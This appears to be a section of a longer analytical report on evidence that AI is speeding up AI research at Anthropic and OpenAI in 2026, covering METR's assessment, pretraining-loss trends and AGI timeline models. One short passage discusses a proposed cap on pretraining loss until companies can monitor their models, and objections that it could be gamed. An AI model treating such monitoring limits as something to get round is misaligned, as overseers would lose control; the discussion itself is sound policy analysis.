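A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

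Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) compares the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9× (95% confidence interval: 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
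| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The result is lower with all developers included, which METR says could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

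Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The public case that the pace doubled therefore rests mainly on the AECI, whose benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the case that AI caused it rests mainly on METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

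The estimate surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to find out how much more. Progress comes from training computation and from better methods, and their growth rates add:

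g = g_compute + g_methods

If computation and methods each contribute half of g, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double g. If methods contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate at which methods improve depends equally on labour L and experimental computation K:

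rate of improvement = √(L × K)

Doubling this rate without extra growth in K takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the pace. Cotra concludes that AI may now have to multiply researchers' work by about ten. This is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, which is much more useful than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

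A tenfold gain is a lot to require, and other evidence supports only a smaller minimum. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' work. If the gain were only twofold, methods would improve 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's formula. With computation contributing the other half, total progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, close to Greenblatt's original expectation. Kwa's figure is a lower bound from a few months earlier, so it does not contradict Cotra's. But most of METR's 80% depends on researchers having gained far more than twofold, and the public evidence for that is largely the researchers' own impressions.

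### One doubling at each company

The writer nostalgebraist thinks reasoning training may explain the acceleration without much help from AI. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace once, in 2024, and Anthropic did so once, in late 2025, so the industry's leading edge is not moving at four times its original speed.

Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist asks why that should not also explain Anthropic's acceleration a year later. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up. After both had doubled their pace, Anthropic was again slightly faster and could take the lead.

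The cause of Anthropic's doubling matters for timelines because forecasters had already included the 2024 acceleration in their trends. Someone who expects time horizons to double every four months has already counted the effect of reasoning training. Anthropic's doubling should change that forecast very little if the company merely reached the same pace late, but if AI assistance caused the doubling, the industry's trend may be about to steepen again.

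The lower result with all developers included also fits nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before October 2025, so including them would raise the earlier rate and make the later change look smaller.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. This is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation, which requires the company to have kept reinforcement learning fairly small until late 2025. That is possible, since DeepSeek's R1 used only about 5% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle the question. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation for the speed-up other than AI, and Anthropic redacted that explanation from METR's report.

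METR and nostalgebraist may mostly agree about how the acceleration began, since METR agrees that other factors mattered in late 2025. They disagree more about what has sustained it. As Nesov argued, the gains from expanding reinforcement learning should eventually fade. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted at least from late 2024 to the end of 2025, so one fast year at Anthropic is too short to rule out expanding reinforcement learning as the cause there too.

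### A jump and a steeper line

METR fitted the AECI scores with a line that bends but never jumps. A large new model could lift the scores suddenly, and such a line would have to treat that lift as faster growth. A more flexible version includes both kinds of change:

y = a + bt + j × s(t) + c × max(0, t − τ)

y is the score, t is the release date and τ is the date of the change. The step function s(t) is 0 before τ and 1 after it, so j is the size of a one-off jump and c is the lasting change in slope. METR's main fit sets j to zero, and c would be zero if Mythos was only a one-off gain.

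A one-off jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, with an extra jump of 6 points in the middle of one year. If a company releases models evenly through that year, the best-fit straight line through their scores rises by 24 points a year. That is 1.6 times the underlying rate, which stayed the same throughout.

Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that its newer internal models do not fit that pattern. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

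dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, accepts this and tries a jump together with a change of slope. In that fit, scores rise 1.63 times as fast after Mythos as before it. If the slope changes only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos existed, the figure is 1.69. dprkay expects a delay because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train its successor. By the same reasoning, Mythos could not have caused an acceleration that began in late 2025. If AI assistance caused it, the first model responsible would have to be Opus 4.5 or something similar.

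The rate of improvement also depends on which models are included. With Mythos and its relatives excluded, scores rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos class. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have been training its smaller models on Mythos's outputs, which would let them catch up quickly but only once.

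dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. Mythos then brought a one-off gain on top of a trend that was already getting steeper. Both parts shorten timelines, but a forecaster who assigns the whole change to the trend will shorten them too much.

The steeper slope may also have causes other than AI becoming better at research. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted by METR named hiring as a major factor. Spending on AI may also have been rising too fast to continue. At OpenAI, a researcher near the top of the range was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, double the amount about five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that,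 only a few more doublings would be affordable.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published more direct evidence about its base models. The measure is simple to compute, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the real text continues with "chocolate", only the probability of "chocolate" counts. The loss is the average over N tokens:

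loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.904, GPT-4o's score, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40%. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to about 42%. These differences look tiny, but they apply to every token the model writes.

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

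Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape might come from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in 2024, with GPT-4o, so the change could have distorted the slow early trend but could not by itself have caused a break in 2026. The test text is a more serious concern because it comes from OpenAI's own code. Raschka says developers routinely adjust the share of code in the training data. Raising that share would lower the loss on code without improving the model equally at everything else.

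Capability measures did not accelerate at the same time. METR finds no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own capability index. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. A model's test results depend on the quality of each token and on how well the model reasons over a long series of tokens. Pretraining loss measures only token quality, while the benchmarks let models write at length. The two factors have contributed different shares of the improvement in OpenAI's models at different times, so overall results can rise steadily while those shares change.

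GPT-4o and o3 support this, since o3 was far more capable at almost the same loss. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models got better mainly at using many tokens, and in 2026 its base models improved instead. The smooth capability trend may therefore consist partly of one-off gains that followed one another closely. Even if reinforcement learning slows down, total progress may not, because pretraining may speed up at the same time. Likewise, a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining does not mean that AGI will arrive seven times sooner.

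### Two years of delayed work

gw argues that OpenAI's sudden improvement needs no new cause. In an account gw considers widely known, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in March 2026, came a base model known as Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

While OpenAI's pretraining was stuck, its computing power kept growing and its researchers kept finding improvements. Once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could apply all of this in a few successively larger training runs. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. A large run usually takes three or four months, which fits within that gap. gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

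The size of the fall allows a rough check of gw's explanation. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.117 in the nine months from February to November 2026. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, the same fall would have taken about 5.3 years. gw's explanation accounts for two of those years as delayed progress, and ordinary progress accounts for another nine months.

| Part of the 2026 fall | Fall in loss | Years at the old rate |
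|---|---|---|
| Nine months of ordinary progress | 0.017 | 0.75 |
| Two years of delayed work | 0.044 | 2.0 |
| Remainder | 0.056 | 2.6 |
| Total | 0.117 | 5.3 |

On these figures, delayed research explains less than half of the fall, and unused computing power or something else must explain about half. But the result is sensitive to METR's ratio. If the loss fell only four times as fast after February, the nine months would contain three years of progress at the old rate, almost exactly the amount gw's account supplies. If it fell ten times as fast, they would contain seven and a half years.

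The old rate may also understate normal progress. If OpenAI was failing to scale up pretraining, 0.022 a year was unusually slow, and two years of research would normally have lowered loss by more than 0.044. The delayed work and nine ordinary months would explain the entire fall if normal progress were about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the measured rate. That is plausible, because GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's after about nine months, equivalent to 0.037 a year, although OpenAI used a much larger training run to achieve that gain.

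Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, have similar losses. Some of the early drop in loss in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI's regular models to a level the company had already reached in February 2025. This is also consistent with a recovery from failure.

The calculation is thus consistent with gw's explanation, but only if unused computing power contributed as well as delayed research, or if the normal rate was about twice the recorded one. If the explanation is right, the loss should fall by about 0.04 a year instead of 0.156 once OpenAI has used its backlog. The unreleased model on OpenAI's chart had an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not yet stopped.

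### Anthropic's loss and the limits of the measure

A company that had not gone through OpenAI's failure should show less of a break in its loss curve. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, allowing a first comparison. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had continued to fall.

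That supports gw in part. OpenAI's sevenfold ratio is partly due to a poor starting period that Anthropic did not have. But delayed work at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. A cause common to both companies, such as larger models or help from AI, could explain it. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared directly, not the losses themselves.

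Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits to their models' loss and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

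The first objection matters most for timelines. At Anthropic, too, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed the loss. An advance that gave agents better executive function might not affect the loss at all.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend a pause in pretraining looking for better training methods. If gw is right about 2026, the improvements would accumulate during the pause and appear together when it ended. The loss would stay flat for a long time and then improve suddenly, and forecasters would again have to decide whether the trend had changed.

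### How to tell a jump from a faster trend

The simplest way to tell a one-off gain from a faster trend is to look at the scores of later models. If a company's scores were rising by 15 points a year before a jump, they should rise another 7.5 points in the six months after it if the old rate returns, or 15 points if the rate has doubled. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a leading model's score is often about two points in either direction, so a few models released over those six months should be enough to show which is happening. It takes longer to distinguish dprkay's combination of a jump and a 1.63-fold increase in slope from METR's 1.9-fold increase without a jump. Starting from 15 points a year, the gains they predict differ by only about four points after twelve months.

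Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1 on the public ECI in December 2025. At 14 points a year, the rate since reasoning models appeared, the best score would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of that pace. This result is preliminary. Epoch AI revised the index during the year, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, and a lead of this size could still be a one-off. If the best models of mid-2027 are further ahead of the old pace, a faster trend becomes much more likely.

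A company could help identify the cause by training a small model every few months with its latest methods and the same amount of computation each time. If those models improved faster than before, its methods would be improving faster; if not, larger training runs would be producing the gains in its products. Raschka asks for something similar, a version of OpenAI's chart with training computation instead of the date on the horizontal axis. But small experiments would miss methods that work only at large scale, as the Transformer's history shows.

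METR saw Anthropic's data on training computation and ruled out faster growth as the cause. This does not rule out a jump, because total computation can grow at a steady average rate while a company divides it unevenly, training several fairly small models and then one very large one. dprkay found it hard to believe that Mythos involved no jump, because Mythos was so much better than Opus 4.7, which was released after Mythos was announced. If Mythos was on the trend in training computation, Opus 4.7 was probably well below that trend.

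Comparing companies can separate causes that affect all of them from causes specific to one. A backlog of delayed work should produce a break in trend only at the company that had it. Reasoning training reached companies at different times and should speed each one up once. Strong AI research assistants became available inside OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly the same time, so if these assistants are the main cause, OpenAI's capability scores should accelerate a second time. METR found no such break in the general indices early in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked near the top of the ECI in November, but that result is too recent to show whether a second acceleration has begun.

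Companies with less access to strong models would be a useful comparison. They should fall further behind if AI assistance drives progress, but catch up, as DeepSeek did after o1, if the gains come from methods that anyone can copy.

### Whether AI will make advances more frequent

Each new training method may raise capability only once, but if AI does much of the research and finds such methods more often, the one-off gains add up to a faster trend.

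The formula used earlier for missing advances shows how much this could matter. Suppose that suitable advances used to arrive every three years on average and that AI now makes them arrive two or three times as often. The chance of having enough of them within two years becomes:

| Advances missing | Old frequency | Twice as often | Three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 74% | 86% |
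| 2 | 14% | 38% | 59% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 32% |

Faster research makes the greatest relative difference when AGI still requires several advances, so it weakens the argument that AGI must be far off because agents lack several abilities. Someone can agree with Patel or Tsvi about everything agents cannot do and still expect AGI much sooner than they do.

Whether the effect compounds depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson divides into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson considers the first stage much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour.

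The second stage is less certain. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and extra labour might be wasted without it. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace without faster growth in computing power, which is evidence against the strictest version of this objection, but a shortage could still appear later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis.

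Evidence for the third stage depends partly on whether AI caused the recent acceleration. Davidson points out that if it did not, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before. nostalgebraist's objection therefore weakens the case for one stage of the loop but strengthens the case for the third. Davidson does not think the evidence settles whether progress would keep accelerating after AI had fully automated AI research, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration did not continue.

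Pachocki suggested that a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them as it already had in mathematics. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, just as it can check a proof, so both kinds of work suit models trained on checkable tasks. Training data is a likely place to start, since automated researchers could test improvements to it by themselves. Patel and Han warn that this source of gains could also run out. Nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, and better selection can improve a fixed supply only so much. Much depends on how well text written by models can replace human writing.

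The comparison is weaker on computing power. An AI can try thousands of approaches to a proof with fairly little of it, whereas testing a training method at full scale can occupy a company's best chips for months. Davidson adds that some of the most valuable methods may work only at scales no one has yet reached, in which case progress would have to wait for more computing power.

A burst of pretraining advances might also not include the advances agents need most. Automated researchers can search fastest when every experiment produces a reliable number, such as pretraining loss. There is no equally quick and reliable score for learning a job over several months. Better base models might still improve this ability indirectly, as they seem to have improved Claude's play in Pokémon. Otherwise, people or AI systems will first have to devise a good test of continual learning. The first results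 of an automated search could then arrive well after the burst Pachocki describes.

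## December 2025 to December 2026: how forecasters turn the evidence into dates

Anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research still has to estimate by how much, and how far AI has left to go. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has made an unusually detailed attempt. In a single update in April 2026, its forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because a burst of progress they had expected to fade had not faded.

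### How the AI Futures Model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The second is an AI that matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. The milestone closest to AGI in the broad sense is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

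The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Engineers then produce code faster, so the company can run more experiments, within the limits of its computing power. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The results improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute again.

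The forecasters' model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how far away the Automated Coder was. The forecasters extended the trend, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and worked out how much effective compute it would take for the trend to reach that horizon. They also allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings of the time horizon that get easier or harder as tasks get longer.

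That last allowance strongly affects the forecast. The project argues that doublings must eventually get faster, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. At a constant pace, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone can move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

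### Later dates in December, earlier dates in April

The December model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than any failure by agents. With the median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the older model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from partly automated research. The older model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's early contribution. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates, mainly of time horizons, each added about a year.

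Kokotajlo also had to decide whether the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 would last. Like Nesov, he thought the speedup probably came from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and would fade. He considered a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. If time horizons kept doubling at a constant rate, his model put the Automated Coder in 2034 using his usual estimate of that rate, and in 2030 using the recent rate of one doubling every four months.

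The slowdown had not appeared by April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

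In a simplified calculation, three quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's date would come from treating the recent pace as a trend, and the rest from a new judgement about what the job requires. Suppose the best agent had an 80% horizon of one hour, and its doubling time stayed constant. Reaching three years of work would take 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year would shorten that by another six months.

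### Why the project came to prefer coding uplift

By August, the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineering at AI companies.

Their main complaint about time horizons was that nobody knows which horizon is long enough. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or a hundred-year horizon would be needed. The two are 10.2 doublings apart, or about 41 months if each doubling takes four months.

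The horizon also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes agents completing programming projects that would take people months or years, provided a computer can easily check the results. It tentatively put the horizon on such tasks at a month or more in March, when METR's estimate for the leading model was about 12 hours. Counted in working hours, a month is nearly four doublings longer than 12 hours.

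Uplift has a clearer endpoint. Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, while the full model gives 32. Using 32 instead of 20 adds only 0.7 of a doubling. But uplift is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how quickly the same engineers would have worked without AI.

### Working the uplift formula

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* is the target and d is the doubling time, the wait is:

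months to target = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimate for uplift in August was 2, meaning that engineers worked twice as fast with AI. Going from 2 to 20 raises the gain over working without AI from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19).

The doubling time is harder to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, which implies a doubling time of roughly two months.

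But Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend, so some of that increase may have been one-off. To correct for this, the project estimated when Anthropic would have reached Mythos's capability if it had stayed on trend. Spreading the same increase over that longer period gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed that uplift was growing more slowly.

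| Interpretation | Doubling time | Wait for the Automated Coder | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey growth at face value | 2 months | 8.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| Corrected for Mythos | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |

Treating part of the gain as one-off therefore moves the date by about six months. Engineers keep whatever speed they gained from Mythos, so the starting point stays at 2, but the forecaster no longer expects similar gains every few months.

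The size of the correction is debatable. A doubling time of 3.5 months implies that Mythos arrived about five and a half months early, but Wiblin's reading of Anthropic's capability index makes it only three months early. A three-month correction would give a doubling time of 2.8 months and a wait of about a year.

The surveys are weaker evidence. The September figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the April figure is a geometric mean from a different survey. Subtracting 1 also magnifies small errors in the September figure. If the true uplift in September was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain only grew sixfold, and the uncorrected doubling time was 2.7 months.

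The wait also depends on the starting level. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR experiment that probably underestimated the benefit because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With his five-month doubling time, the wait is 44 months from 1.04 and 13 months from the surveyed level of 4. Combining the level of 4 in April with the two-month doubling time would have put the Automated Coder in September 2026. But METR, which finished a visit to Anthropic in late October, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, so the forecasters were right to discount what staff said about their own productivity.

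### Whether uplift measures independence

A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them, because an AI that only multiplies programmers' output produces nothing without them, however large the multiplier. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speedup indicates how close it is to doing all of it. The reader answered that turning a manager's vague request into a working system is different from carrying out a programmer's plan.

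The objection is strongest if AI cannot do some necessary task at all. Suppose tasks that AI can do take no time, and people do the rest. An uplift of 20 then means that people still do 5% of the original work. Without AI, the company's output would fall to a twentieth of its current level. Without engineers, its output would depend on how well AI did the remaining 5%. If AI could do that work, even slowly or poorly, the company might still prefer keeping the AI to keeping the engineers, because AI alone would only have to produce more than a twentieth of current output. But if the 5% included something essential that AI could not do, such as remembering why earlier designs had failed, the company would need at least some of its engineers.

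An Automated Coder would also speed up research by much less than it speeds up coding. METR (2026) uses a simple formula for converting one into the other:

research uplift = (increase in code)^β

β is the share of research time spent on coding. With β at one half, eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, and twenty times as much makes them 4.5 times as productive. The formula assumes that AI does not help with anything except code, which METR calls pessimistic.

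### How much agreement between methods is worth

Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder milestone. The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027* as a check. In August, it estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, the milestone comes about 21 months after publication, so it would come after 28 months, in mid-2027, at 75% speed and in early 2028 at 60%.

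This agreement is less reassuring than it seems because time horizons, revenue and uplift all feed into the same model of computing power and research, and all three rose quickly over the same recent period. The forecasters also chose many inputs by judgement. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple formula before settling his uplift estimates.

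Revenue is probably the weakest of the three. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. But as readers pointed out, customers may buy more without AI becoming more independent, and competition may hold prices down even as AI does become more independent. The project had already assumed that revenue growth would slow from its recent tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

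### Three ways to allow for poor memory and planning

A forecaster can allow for agents' weaknesses by requiring more capability before counting the milestone as reached. This usually changes the date little. Requiring a horizon ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace. That may be enough time to fix careless mistakes and poor use of notes, which have improved as agents' other abilities have. It is not enough to ensure that agents can learn from experience, because METR's tasks are self-contained, and an agent could handle longer and longer ones without learning anything from one to the next.

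Another approach is to assume a long tail of difficult tasks. Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons at all. The share of AI research that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E_half))

E is effective compute, E_half is the level at which AI can do half the work, and v measures how quickly further progress automates the rest. The curve never reaches 100%, so people have to do the remaining work.

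Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about a thousandfold and about a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute. An increase of that size would take 2.7 to 7.5 years at the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, which are fivefold a year from software and 2.6-fold a year from computing power. Automation shortens that time by speeding up research. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

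The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding but lets it level off at 105% instead of 100%, so that AI eventually learns to do every task. Kwa calls the figure somewhat arbitrary, but it has a large effect. With a ceiling of 101%, going from the halfway point to full automation would take about one and a half times as many tenfold increases in effective compute, and with a ceiling of 100%, AI would never reach full automation.

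A long tail is a reasonable way to represent planning if agents get a little better at it with each generation, but a bad one if planning depends on a discovery that hasn't been made. In both models, enough computation eventually automates any task, even one that would in reality require a new method of learning.

Some forecasters also add time for obstacles the model omits. In December, Lifland moved his median from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, among other things. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and in hindsight considered the later date more accurate. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo moved the model's August date only one month earlier.

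The following calculation gives an idea of how large such an allowance should be. Suppose there is a chance q that the milestone needs a separate discovery, that suitable discoveries arrive at random every m years on average, and that everything else will be ready in T years. The chance that a necessary discovery is still missing by then is e^(−T/m), and the further wait averages m years, so:

average delay = q × m × e^(−T/m)

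With an even chance that a discovery is necessary, the average delays are:

| Everything else is ready in | Discoveries every 3 years | Discoveries every 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 10 months | 33 months |
| 5 years | 3 months | 21 months |

Lifland's extra year and a half is reasonable by this standard, although he did not add it specifically for memory. A shorter original forecast needs a larger allowance, because researchers have less time to find what is missing. Kokotajlo's dates therefore depend on a low value of q.

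In December, he named continual learning and the ability to learn from few examples as the two most plausible limits of current AI, but doubted that automating AI research required either. He argued that companies could pool experience from every copy of a model, update its weights regularly, give it huge collections of files and quickly build training environments for new tasks. He expected the missing discoveries to follow soon after these systems had sped up research.

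This is plausible for an Automated Coder, since programmers already get a lot of work from agents that rely on notes. It is much less convincing for TED-AI, which must also match top experts at learning. The date for TED-AI then depends on how quickly automated researchers could solve a problem that has no fast, reliable test. Halstead has a related worry about coding itself, that uplift could stop growing exponentially if agents' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill. He also mentions a reason for earlier dates, which is that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, at least on problems with checkable answers.

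### Wiblin's list

Wiblin forecast when AI research and development would be fully automated by asking whether each piece of the year's evidence had surprised him. In July 2026, he counted five reasons for earlier dates: useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he expected, revenue had grown faster, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, Mythos had put capabilities three months ahead of schedule, and running AI for longer was cheaper than he had thought.

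He did not count the rapid growth of time horizons as new evidence, because he had already expected it. The continued failures on messy tasks pushed him towards later dates, and he could not decide what AI's discoveries in mathematics implied. Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year. In January, full automation in 2027 would have shocked him, but he found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he considered 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible.

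Redwood Research found that AI's cost per completed task had stayed at about 3% of a human's, even as the tasks got longer. This weakened the argument that longer thinking would make AI too expensive, because a company could spend about thirty times as much on an important task before AI cost as much as a person. Wiblin notes that this extra spending would raise performance only once.

His list could exaggerate the total by counting useful agents, higher revenue and faster research separately, when all three may result from the same improvement in coding. A model would partly avoid this problem. He also treated Mythos as a one-off gain because progress had returned to its old rate over the following two months. He said another acceleration would be a big deal, and the faster progress of Anthropic's later models suggests that there was one.

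Wiblin also names four questions that could keep AGI a decade or more away:

- How many different skills must AI have before it can improve itself without people?
- Do current models lack an ability that existing training cannot easily supply, such as original insight or learning from few examples?
- How much does training on checkable tasks improve other work?
- Would automating research help much if companies still lacked computing power for experiments?

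He thinks these questions explain most of the disagreement between people in the industry who expect superintelligence in 2028 and those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. If he is right, a precise measurement of coding uplift could leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

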